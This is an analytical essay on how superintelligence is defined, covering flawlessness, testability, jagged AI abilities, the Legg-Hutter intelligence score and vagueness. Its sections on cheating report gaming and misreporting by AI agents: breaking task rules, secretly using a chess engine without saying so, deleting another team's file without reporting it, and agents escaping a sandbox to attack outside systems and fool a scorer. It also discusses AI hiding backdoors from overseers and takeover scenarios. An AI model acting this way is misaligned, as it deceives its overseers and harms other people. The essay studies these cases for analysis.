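Recovery also has limits. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In most of the others, the agents would have repeated the same bad plan. Some actions also can't be undone, such as sending a message or releasing a virus. The argument from long tasks therefore holds for steps that nobody can reverse, where a superintelligence would need very high reliability. At other steps, it would need to be good at noticing and repairing errors.

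### A sharp line

The remaining argument is that we should define superintelligence as flawless because a good definition makes clear which systems it covers. "Greatly exceeds humans" doesn't, because nobody has said how much is enough, while "makes no mistakes" sets an exact threshold.

A precise definition isn't much use if nothing we want to talk about meets it. A school could define a "gifted" pupil as one who will never get a question wrong, and everyone would know what it meant, but no child would qualify. A requirement that superintelligence be flawless is also less exact than it looks, because "flawless" could mean infallible, optimal or several other things. A definition could be exact without requiring perfection, for example by requiring a machine to beat a particular group of experts by a particular margin.

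Not every discussion needs an exact line between AGI and superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues ask how AI might get from one to the other, and for that they need only a large difference between the two.

### Why mistakes may be unavoidable

There is also a case that a superintelligence would certainly make mistakes, however advanced it became. It has three parts.

Part of the case is that knowing facts about something is different from knowing how to do it. People mostly learn practical skills by trying, failing and adjusting, so somebody who has read every book on cycling will still fall off at first. Books help because they record what earlier people tried, but a superintelligence attempting something entirely new would have no earlier attempts to read about.

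As a system becomes more capable, it can also take on harder problems, and there are always some at the edge of its ability. A mountaineer who has mastered the Alps may go to the Himalayas and start making mistakes again. Generalisation is also imperfect, because a system learns from a limited number of cases and will sooner or later meet one that differs from all of them in a way that matters.

One objection is that knowledge can greatly reduce the failure that learning requires, as schooling shows. Existing data may contain far more practical knowledge than people have extracted from it. If so, a machine might use that knowledge to succeed on its first attempt at things no one has ever tried.

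A more ambitious objection is that mistakes would almost disappear above some level of intelligence, because the machine could practise in simulations. A simulation can be easier to get right than a direct model of what it describes. It may contain millions of identical parts, such as water molecules, that all follow the same few rules, so the machine has less to learn from data. The machine could use simulated atoms to work out a faster model of molecules, use that to model cells, and so on up to people and societies. This might work well for chemistry, but each faster model leaves something out, so a model of societies would rest on several layers of approximation. The machine also couldn't simulate a smarter machine without, in effect, building one.

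Other objections are that a superintelligence would make mistakes but that they would not matter much. Humans make mistakes, such as the error in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and still outcompete chimpanzees for land. A machine might also not need to attempt the hardest problems. If it could think of a hundred plans for achieving its goal and needed only one to succeed, the other 99 could fail.

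The argument that mistakes are unavoidable is convincing against infallibility but much weaker against optimality, because even the best possible learner makes mistakes while it learns how its surroundings work. A failed experiment is not a flaw if it was the best one to try. The point about harder problems also assumes that the machine answers all of them, when it could say "I don't know" instead.

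### The claim that superintelligence is impossible

La Forte agrees that a superintelligence would have to be flawless, and he concludes that nobody can build one. He argues that a machine that never needs experiments must contain an exact simulation of the world, and that such a simulation would take infinite computation.

La Forte gives the example of materials science. Engineers design a new material using theory and simulations, but they still have to test it because it may have some property that nobody allowed for. He thinks a superintelligence would have to produce a working formula on the first attempt.

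Getting the formula right wouldn't require an exact simulation of the world. Suppose an engineer needs a cable that can hold ten tonnes. If a rough simulation predicts that a cable made of a new alloy will hold 15, and the simulation is never off by more than a fifth, the engineer knows the alloy is strong enough without knowing where each atom is. La Forte's demand for an exact simulation is reasonable only for a machine that has to answer every possible question about the world. Such a machine is probably impossible, since it would have to contain a complete copy of the world while being only part of that world.

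La Forte's argument applies only to the strict definition because that definition bans experiments. Neither Good nor Bostrom said that a superintelligence must do without them. Suppose a laboratory has to make 500 samples to find a good alloy, while a machine finds a better one after making five. A machine with that advantage in every field would far surpass human researchers and so meet the comparative definitions. La Forte would call it "supercharged general intelligence", and he says it could make existing economic theory useless. He disagrees with the comparative definitions mainly about what to call such a machine.

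Narayanan and Kapoor reject the concept itself. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", whereas La Forte thinks the idea makes sense but that nobody can achieve it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, lowering the standard from perfection to "much better than people" would not solve the problem, because their objection also applies to the usual comparative definitions.

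### Testing for flawlessness

Suppose somebody claimed to have built a flawless machine. A long run of correct answers would only put a limit on its error rate. If it answered 10,000 independent questions without an error, the highest error rate *ε* that we couldn't rule out with 95 percent confidence would be given by

(1 − *ε*)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *ε* ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03 percent.

In general, the upper limit on the error rate after *n* correct answers in a row is about 3/*n*. Even with an error rate of 0.03 percent, a machine with a perfect test record would fail about a quarter of all tasks with 1,000 steps, if each step were like one of the test questions and nobody corrected any mistakes. A single wrong answer would show that the machine was not infallible.

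Testing whether a system is flawless also requires a way to check its answers. This is easy in arithmetic, and a proof checker can do it for formal mathematics. But if the system recommends an economic policy that no expert would have thought of, there may be no way to find out whether a better one existed. Choosing the questions is difficult too. *ASI-Bench* (2026), a set of difficult research problems for AI, acknowledges that no fixed benchmark can fully represent the range of problems future systems will face.

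### What a proof could show

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases, so it might succeed where testing fails. The main obstacle is Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns properties that depend only on which output a program gives for each input. No general method can correctly decide which programs have such a property, unless every program has it or none does.

No program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it plays tic-tac-toe perfectly. Suppose such a checker existed. For any program *P*, we could write a new program that runs *P*, ignores the result, and then plays perfect tic-tac-toe. The new program plays perfectly if *P* eventually stops, and never makes a move if *P* runs forever. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which is the halting problem, and no program can solve that.

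In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues used Rice's theorem to argue that no general method can determine whether a machine is intelligent, or whether it will harm people. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, replies that the theorem probably doesn't apply. Two programs can give identical answers while one takes a second and the other takes a century, and few people would call the slow one intelligent. Fox uses I. J. Good's definition of superintelligence, under which a machine would have to beat people even at very fast chess. Whether a program is superintelligent would then depend partly on how it works, but Rice's theorem covers only what a program outputs.

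Fox concludes that it remains an open question whether a general test for superintelligence exists. The speed requirement is a conjecture, and he proves that some properties that depend on how a program works are undecidable anyway.

Under the strict definition, a time limit makes it possible to check whether a program is flawless only if the number of questions is also limited. A checker could give a tic-tac-toe program one second for each of the fewer than 6,000 positions and see whether it always made a good move. Addition has no such limit, because there are infinitely many sums. Given any program *P*, we can number the sums and write an adding program that runs *P* for *n* steps when asked for sum number *n*. It gives a wrong answer if *P* has stopped by then and the right answer otherwise. The adding program answers every sum in a limited time, but it is flawless exactly when *P* never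 stops. A general test for flawless addition would therefore solve the halting problem.

These results are about methods that would have to work for every program. They don't rule out proving that a particular program is correct, and programmers can write programs in ways that make such proofs easier. Fox argues that people likewise don't have to judge an arbitrary AI, because they decide what goes into the ones they build. He worries, though, that modern AI models are so hard to understand that we might as well not have built them ourselves. A proof also needs an exact statement of what counts as a right answer, which we have for addition but not for whether a medicine is safe.

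### What alignment arguments assume

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Many arguments about it require only an AI that is better than the people overseeing it, though they often seem to involve a perfect machine. Suppose an AI writes a large program and hides a way to take control of the program later. To succeed, it only has to be better at hiding things than its overseers are at finding them. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of AI, predicts that strong AI systems will "fall well outside the human capability range". That would be enough for this kind of argument, even if the systems sometimes made mistakes.

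Other arguments assume more. One is that a superintelligence would recognise any trap people could design, such as a password left where the AI can find it, to see whether it will misuse it. This argument requires the AI to be efficient relative to humans, at least at recognising traps. Overseers could still catch an AI that was superhuman in general but fallible. If it fell for one trap in fifty, 200 independent traps would catch it at least once with a probability of about 98 percent.

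The ideal agent matters most in arguments about goals. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity, then looks for weaknesses in it. An early step in that argument is that superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed. Two of the reasons are that goal-directed systems would be valuable and that training may produce them by accident, and neither requires the machine to be perfect. Grace also lists "coherence arguments", which may imply that a system with some goals will become more strongly goal-directed over time.

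Coherence arguments start from the observation that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money for nothing. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap to a drink she prefers. If she starts with juice, she will pay to swap it for coffee, then tea, then juice again, ending with the same drink and three pennies less. An ideal agent would never let this happen, and under certain assumptions it would act as though it were maximising a single consistent score. A real system has much less reason to become so consistent, because it may never meet anyone who exploits its inconsistencies. The conclusion that a superintelligence would pursue one goal relentlessly is therefore less certain for a system that merely exceeds humans.

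Understanding a goal is different from sharing it. A good poker player knows what her opponent is hoping for and tries to prevent it. Some people argue that a perfect, maximally intelligent AI could not be misaligned because it would understand what people want, but that understanding would not guarantee that it shared their goals.

### Powerful and fallible

La Forte warns against being reassured by the impossibility of a flawless machine. He thinks people who treat superintelligence as the only serious threat can put off worrying about the disruption that existing AI is already causing.

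*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* similarly argues that an AI might not need to be brilliant to take over, because people may respond very badly. Most takeover stories instead have a brilliant machine defeating a fairly competent civilisation. In the essay's scenario, AIs slightly above human level work with human sympathisers on a dangerous virus. The work is slow, and some of it appears on public blogs, but nobody with the power to stop it does so. As evidence of human carelessness, the essay describes a bug at OpenAI that reversed a model's reward signal. The model learned to write the most sexually explicit text it could, and the team, who were asleep during training, found out only after it had finished.

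One commenter on the essay replied that a weaker AI would be less likely to kill everyone. It might instead cause a disaster that wrecks the factories and laboratories AI development depends on but leaves survivors. That is a fair objection to the claim about extinction, though such a disaster could still kill a great many people. *Slopworld 2035* tells a story in which even AI that is less intelligent than people ruins humanity, because people trust it too much.

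A superintelligence could also do harm by accident, even if its intentions were good. If it tried something entirely new in physics or biology, people might not understand the work well enough to foresee a mistake. If it knew this, it might refuse some of their riskier requests. Its errors could also be more widespread than human errors. Doctors have different gaps in their knowledge, so they rarely all make the same mistake, but every copy of an AI doctor could misjudge the same drug on the same day.

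## Systems that are superhuman and flawed at once

Anthropic's AI model Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. In test results the company published the same month, its newest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, matched professionals on fewer than half of a large set of ordinary freelance jobs. Systems like these are hard to place under any definition that compares machines with people. The strict definition excludes them, but it would also exclude far weaker systems.

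### Ordinary paid work

The freelance jobs make up a test called the Remote Labor Index. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought past work from experienced freelancers and collected 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation and data analysis. They left out physical work and projects that need contact with other people. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows one project, where a client wants a copy of an engagement ring with a different centre stone.

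An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Human judges compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if its work meets the brief at least as well and a reasonable client would accept it.

The best score has risen quickly. The table combines figures from Mazeika and colleagues, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Date | Best system | Projects done at least as well as the professional |
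|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Some of the improvement came from a better setup. In the July tests, a separate AI agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files, checking them against the brief and sending faulty work back. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models. But much of the recent gain probably comes from the model itself, since the previous version, Fable 5.1, scores only 17.9 percent in Anthropic's own comparison.

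Fable 5.2, which is related to a system that proves famous theorems, scored 41.3 percent when its work was measured against that of a different specialist on each kind of project. It might still outscore any single person, since an architect who also had to mix audio and animate a cartoon would probably fail most of the 240 projects. But it doesn't come close to meeting the comparative definitions of superintelligence, because most of them set the best people in each field as the standard, and it fell short of an ordinary professional on most of these projects.

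### Cheating on tasks

Agents also sometimes cheat, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines as breaking the rules of a task, or going outside its scope, to reach the goal by a shortcut. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), AISI asked five models to find a hidden code by hacking into a simulated computer system, under rules that limited what they could attack. An AI monitor searched the record of each run for rule-breaking. All five models tried to cheat at least some of the time, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4.

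A configuration error made one task impossible. The model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems, and set off a security alert.

The security company Gray Swan published newer figures on 1 December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

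| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These estimates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

The rate of cheating also depends heavily on the situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on teams of agents, using six leading models. When told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see what their teammates had done. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated.

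Whether a model appears to cheat can depend on how the rules are worded. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that he was testing its "ability to play chess" against a top chess program. Astra secretly used a chess engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself. Astra played all five new games without the engine and lost. At least some of what looked like cheating may have been a misunderstanding, although that doesn't explain why Astra never mentioned the engine.

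Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their offline environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. People would struggle to coordinate on that scale, but the agents did so to avoid doing the task properly.

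This also makes some of AI's strengths harder to measure, because a high score may come from a shortcut. In one freelance project, GPT-5.5 handed in fake pictures of a 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model. AI judges overrated GPT-5.5's freelance work by a factor of nearly three. A mathematical proof that Lean has checked is much better evidence of ability.

### Strange intelligence

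Many researchers call this sort of ability profile "jagged", including O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think we should expect such a profile from minds built differently from ours. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". A strange intelligence may be far better than people in one area and far worse in another, and may combine brilliant insights with bizarre errors in the same area.

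The main example is software that recognises objects in photographs. Researchers can make it confidently mislabel a picture with changes too slight for people to notice. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the software was responding consistently to patterns that people cannot see. Critics have taken the errors as proof that it never learned what the objects look like, but on this account it makes sensible use of real information in the picture that a person would not use.

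People have blind spots too. Two lines of equal length can look unequal when their arrowheads point in different directions, even to people who know about the illusion. A machine that measured the lines correctly could conclude that humans are hopeless at geometry. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that this would be the same mistake as dismissing an AI because of one ridiculous error.

Their argument also applies to impressive results. People who do well on IQ puzzles may also tend to do well at other things, so their scores can reflect more than skill at puzzles. We can't assume the same connection in a machine. A model might get an excellent IQ score but be unable to plan a holiday, or prove theorems but be unable to copy a ring.

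The Remote Labor Index provides some support for this. If the same things were difficult for AI and for people, AI should do worst on the projects that took professionals longest. 新智元 reports that this pattern holds in areas such as programming but not on the index.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that a single strange error is weak evidence about a system's general intelligence, but failing at most projects in a broad sample of paid work is direct evidence about the breadth of its abilities. An error can also matter a great deal even if it isn't evidence about general intelligence. A hospital wouldn't keep a scanner that sometimes mistook a tumour for healthy tissue just because it was responding to real patterns in the image.

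### Five domains, three verdicts

An example shows how an uneven profile affects the definitions. Suppose we divide all mental work into five domains and score a machine against the best human in each, where 1 means they are equal. The machine scores 3, 2, 1.5, 1.2 and 0.6.

| Rule | What the scores show | Is the machine superhuman? |
|---|---|---|
| Better in all domains | The lowest score is 0.6 | No |
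| Better in virtually all domains | Four scores out of five are above 1 | Only if 80 percent is enough |
| Better on average | The mean is 8.3 ÷ 5 = 1.66 | Yes |

Good uses the first rule, while Bostrom and Hendrycks et al. use versions of the second. Legg and Hutter's measure follows the third. It is a weighted average, so a machine could score highly while being useless in some environments.

Most of these definitions also require a large margin, which makes the middle rule harder to meet. If "greatly" exceeding humans means scoring at least 1.5, the machine qualifies in only three domains.

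The count depends on where someone draws the boundaries between domains. Suppose the weak domain is long-term memory. If a psychologist divided it into memory for facts, events and skills, and the machine scored 0.6 on each, the same machine would beat the best humans in four domains out of seven instead of four out of five. If someone divided only the strongest domain, into ten parts, it would beat them in 13 out of 14. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make this objection to any single scale of intelligence, since nobody has a uniquely correct list of goals and environments or a correct way to weight them.

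Another problem with averages is that some scores, such as those for speed and accuracy, have no common unit. Even if every domain uses the same kind of test, the result can depend on which of several reasonable ways we use to compare scores. Suppose each of five domains has a test of 100 questions, and the best human gets 90 right on every one. The machine gets 99, 98, 97, 96 and 45 right. If we divide the machine's correct answers by the human's in each domain, the average is 0.97, slightly below human level. If we instead divide the human's mistakes by the machine's, the average is 4.2, far above human level.

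Requiring a machine to be better in all domains avoids this problem, because we only need to know who did better in each one. Requiring it to be better in "virtually all" domains also avoids it, once someone has fixed the list of domains and the number of exceptions. So the objection to a single scale of intelligence doesn't defeat every definition of superintelligence. It is a much stronger objection to claims that a system is "smarter than humans overall".

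Nobody can yet apply the "all domains" rule, because most domains have no good test. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 AI benchmarks with an official list of 923 occupations. Only 208 of those occupations include a task that at least five benchmark questions cover. These include 29 of the 36 computing and mathematics occupations, but only 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Mercor counts only certain kinds of benchmark, so the true coverage may be better. Still, researchers seem to have tested AI most thoroughly in areas where it is strong, and it may have unmeasured weaknesses elsewhere.

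### Whether the gaps will close

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that people should stop sorting AI into narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. They expect future systems to have a broad range of abilities without passing through a humanlike stage. A single label would then hide what users need to know about a system. Labels such as "safe" have the same problem. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests, but Google's newest models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

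Another view is that the gaps are temporary and training on a wider range of tasks will fill them. This requires AI to improve continuously across a broad range of tasks, a pattern that *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) calls a rising tide. The opposite pattern is a crashing wave, a sudden surge on a small set of tasks.

Fable 5.2 scored higher than Fable 5.1 on all eleven tests for which Anthropic's table gives percentage scores for both models. It improved most where the older model was weak, gaining an average of 25 percentage points on the five tests where Fable 5.1 scored lowest, compared with 9 points on the five where it scored highest. Its score rose from 27.6 to 64.9 percent on a test of controlling simulated robots, and from 44.8 to 73.4 percent on a test of reading charts.

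This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that already scores 80 percent can't gain 25 points. A fairer measure is the share of remaining failures that each update removed. Fable 5.2 removed an average of 37 percent on the weak tests and 29 percent on the strong ones, so the weak areas improved only slightly faster. Anthropic also chose which tests to publish, and wider training could raise scores on well-known tests without helping much with untested jobs.

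Cheating doesn't seem to disappear as models become more capable. AISI found no clear trend, and it attributes the differences largely to how companies train their models. In July 2026, Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reported that the testing organisation METR had caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tried in the same environment. By December, another OpenAI model had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's tests. Because the tests differ, these results can't show how much OpenAI's models improved, but they suggest that capable models don't inevitably cheat often.

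There is therefore strong evidence that known weaknesses are shrinking, but only weak evidence that AI's abilities are becoming more even. A machine could meet the "all domains" rule without becoming more even. Suppose the scores in the five-domain example rose from 3 to 10 in the best domain and from 0.6 to 1.1 in the worst. The gap between best and worst would grow from 2.4 to 8.9, but the machine would now be better than every human in all five domains.

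Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that this will happen, because they think people will probably keep some advantages as long as AI has a different architecture from the brain. A different architecture is a good reason to expect a different pattern of strengths, but it doesn't mean AI must stay below human level at anything. Freelance work looked like a lasting human advantage in October 2025, when the best AI could do one project in forty.

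## Whether a line separates AGI from superintelligence

A line between AGI and superintelligence would be easiest to draw if every system could be ranked on one scale. A scale based on average performance over a list of tasks depends on which tasks are chosen. Legg and Hutter tried to avoid that choice by including every task that a computer could set.

### The Legg-Hutter score

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter give an agent the score

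Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the score, which lies between 0 and 1.
- *π* is the agent, meaning a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment, such as a game, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- Σ means that we add up the results for every environment a computer could simulate, provided its total reward never exceeds 1.
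- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The length depends on a "reference machine", in effect a choice of programming language.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, so failing in the simpler one lowers an agent's score 128 times as much.

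This is why Deep Blue scores very low. It collects nearly all the reward available in chess, but chess takes many bits to describe, and Deep Blue can't play anything else. Legg and Hutter argue that it ranks below a program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward and usually repeats the best one.

Planning ahead raises the score further. In one example, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Over the first two turns, resting earns 3/64 and climbing then sliding earns 16/64, but an agent that looks only at the next reward will nearly always rest.

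AIXI, which gives environments the same weights as the score does, has the highest score, but it doesn't always win. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a man lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player is saying yes every time, but saying yes to that one makes the man pull out a gun and shoot. A less intelligent player who hadn't spotted the pattern might say no and live. The score measures average performance across environments, so the optimal agent can still fail in some of them.

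No computer program can equal AIXI's score, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that programs can get as close to it as you like. For example, a program could store AIXI's first thousand moves in a table and then do anything, because the paper's version of the score gives very little weight to rewards far in the future. Such a table exists mathematically, though nobody has a general way to work out its entries. So there is no gap just below AIXI's score where a line between AGI and superintelligence could go.

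### The choice of reference machine

Leike and Hutter's main result is much more damaging. They show that the ranking of agents depends on the choice of reference machine, and that a bad choice can reverse it.

The choice of reference machine matters less for pure prediction, because changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. Agents that act have no such guarantee. For any rule a computer can follow, such as "do nothing", Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine that gives a very high weight to a world where any departure from the rule brings zero reward forever. If the rule is "do nothing", an AIXI agent built on this machine will do nothing unless it expects almost no reward from inaction. It never learns that it was wrong about the punishment, because it would have to break the rule to find out.

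If the rule is bad enough, this AIXI scores close to the lowest possible on an ordinary reference machine. If the examiner uses the strange machine instead, "do nothing" scores close to the maximum.

They also describe a weighting that puts 99.9 percent of the weight on a single world, where the agent's first action decides whether it gets full reward forever or none. Every agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001. This produces a sharp line, but it separates agents only by their first action in that world.

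Leike and Hutter agree that we should consider these machines unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural one. We could accept only machines that can run an ordinary machine's programs with a short translator, but someone would have to choose the ordinary machine, and the requirement may not exclude much. Ten extra bits are enough for one of the strange machines, even if it makes AIXI follow the rule whenever the expected reward from following it is more than a thousandth of the maximum. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which extends the theory to several agents, still acknowledges that a bad choice of machine can stop AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

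An agent at the top of the scale can also be the wrong one for a particular job. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that you wouldn't want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, a universal AI. Google's self-driving system starts with a good deal of knowledge about roads, while AIXI would have to learn from experience to stop at red lights.

If we drop the weights and compare agents only by which does better in more environments, we can fail to get a ranking. Suppose three systems compete in medicine, law and engineering. From best to worst, the order is A, C, B in medicine, B, A, C in law, and C, B, A in engineering. Then A beats C in two fields out of three, C beats B in two, and B beats A in two, so there is no overall order from worst to best on which to draw a line.

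*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) treats this kind of comparison as an election in which environments vote between agents. With finitely many environments, Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows that one environment must decide every result if the voting method meets two modest conditions: a unanimous vote wins, and the choice between two agents depends only on how the environments rank those two. With infinitely many environments, some methods meet both conditions without giving one environment that power, but mathematicians can only prove that such methods exist and can't write one down. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the Legg-Hutter score because the score counts how much reward each agent earns as well as which agent earns more, but it needs weights because it adds up those rewards.

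AIXI is clearly more intelligent than Deep Blue on any sensible reference machine. But because the scores depend on the reference machine, no single score, such as 0.7, marks the start of superintelligence on all of them. Nobody could measure such a score exactly anyway, and Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that even a practical test isn't straightforward to build.

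### A continuum without a threshold

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the score only as a guide to their continuum, which ends at AIXI. They see no need for an exact threshold between AGI and ASI, as long as the two differ significantly.

One might object that there is no real distinction without a threshold. The sorites paradox is a precise form of this objection. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding a grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so it seems that no amount of sand is a heap.

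Suppose engineers start with a system equal to one median person and improve it by 0.1 percent at a time. We measure each version by the largest well-organised group of people that it can equal at mental work. Version 694 can equal two people. Version 23,038 can equal ten billion, which is more than there are. Now consider this argument:

1. The original system is not a superintelligence.
2. An improvement of 0.1 percent never turns a system that isn't a superintelligence into one that is.
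3. So version 23,038 is not a superintelligence.

The conclusion is absurd, and the argument also works backwards. If we start from version 23,038 and take away 0.1 percent at a time, we end up calling a median person a superintelligence. An argument that leads to both conclusions can't be a good reason to think the two ends are the same.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared the question of whether a line separates AGI from superintelligence to a drive to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. A driver from Los Angeles can't say exactly where the Bay Area begins, and two locals might disagree by twenty miles. But Los Angeles is clearly outside it and San Francisco is clearly inside, so the driver can plan the trip, estimate the arrival time and know when it is over without settling where the edge is.

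A vague boundary is also different from an ambiguous word. Aguilera Briones complains that people answer both "yes" and "no" when asked whether the same system is AGI. This happens because they use different definitions, and they could fix it by agreeing on one. But even an agreed definition is vague if it says "far surpasses", because that phrase has borderline cases.

Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong in the sorites argument. Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, think the second premise is false because one particular upgrade turns the system into a superintelligence, though nobody can find out which. Supervaluationists, following Kit Fine, consider all the reasonable ways to make the word "superintelligence" precise and count a statement as true if it holds on every one. They therefore accept that some upgrade is the first to produce a superintelligence, since each precise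 definition has a first one. But they don't count this as true of any particular upgrade, because the definitions pick different ones.

On a third view, truth comes in degrees. A version in the middle is a superintelligence to degree 0.5, and the second premise is very slightly untrue at each step. These small errors add up over 23,000 steps. Contextualists think the boundary shifts with the conversation and never falls between the two versions someone is comparing at the time.

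All of these theories agree about the clear cases. Epistemicism comes closest to giving us a line, but nobody could locate it, so it wouldn't help a regulator.

In practice, the borderline cases may not matter for long. Engineers release a few versions a year, not 23,000, and a single update in November 2026 more than doubled Claude's score on freelance jobs. If progress is fast enough, developers could pass most of the disputed region in a few releases, but if it slows near human level, people might argue about the same borderline system for decades.

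### A human standard that keeps rising

The human baseline shifts as people's tools improve. With search engines, people can do research in an afternoon that would once have taken weeks in a library, and they now use AI too.

If superintelligence is defined as surpassing people, it matters a great deal which tools those people can use. Suppose they have the best technology available, including the machine being tested. They can always ask the machine and copy its answer, so a sensible group will do at least as well as the machine, apart from a short delay. No machine could then surpass people in the quality of its answers.

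A test for superintelligence could compare a model with people who use all the earlier models. Suppose each new model works 20 percent faster than people using the previous one, and people who adopt the new model soon work as fast as it does. After 20 models, the newest is about 38 times as fast as people without AI, but no model was ever more than 20 percent faster than people using the one before it. If superintelligence requires a large lead over people using earlier models, none of these models qualifies, even though models well before the 20th might qualify when compared with people without AI.

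Genewein and colleagues avoid this by fixing the baseline at 2010 technology, but they then compare machines with people whose tools are out of date. A machine could count as a superintelligence by that standard and still be less capable than a company in 2040. A fixed date is therefore more useful for tracking progress than for deciding whether people can still control a machine.

### One system or a million

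Whether a system is superintelligent may depend on how many copies of it are running and how fast they run. Genewein and colleagues consider millions or billions of human-level AGIs, each running orders of magnitude faster than it did at first. They think it would be hard to deny that this was the step from AGI to superintelligence, even though no single AGI had gained a new kind of ability.

If enough copies of an AGI together count as a superintelligence, the boundary depends on hardware as much as on software. A company could run one copy on Monday, rent enough chips to run ten million on Tuesday, and go back to one on Wednesday. It is unclear whether that company would have owned a superintelligence for a day. Adding the copies one at a time gives another sorites series, in which nobody can say which copy made the difference.

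Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that better hardware and algorithms cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. Suppose the smallest group of copies that would count as a superintelligence costs $1 billion to run. If that cost fell fourfold each year, it would be about a quarter of a million dollars after six years and just under $1,000 after ten. Many households could then afford to cross a line that only a few governments and companies could afford to cross at first, even if no one had invented a better AI.

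More copies might not be enough. Groups of people benefit from members with different skills, and Genewein and colleagues call it an open question how much identical models can gain from working together. Alexander says it seems intuitively plausible that more intelligent members make a more intelligent team, but he wants to investigate this mathematically rather than assume it. For example, two brilliant surgeons who both insist on leading an operation may do worse than a good surgeon and a good assistant.

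Another problem is deciding what counts as one system. A licensing authority could inspect a company that ran ten million copies of an AGI. But Genewein and colleagues also describe a market of AI agents from many owners, coordinated by prices and auctions, which might solve problems that none of its members could understand. Every agent in that market could be an AGI, but there would be no single machine to call superintelligent and no single owner to apply for a licence for the whole market.

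### Whether true AGI is already superintelligent

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, argues that there is no line to find, because AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent is general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn.
2. Some agents can learn things that no human can.
3. So humans are not general, and a machine that is general can do things that no human can.
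4. Such a machine could be faster than people, work as a group and think in ways that people can't, which covers all three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence.
5. So AGI is superintelligence.

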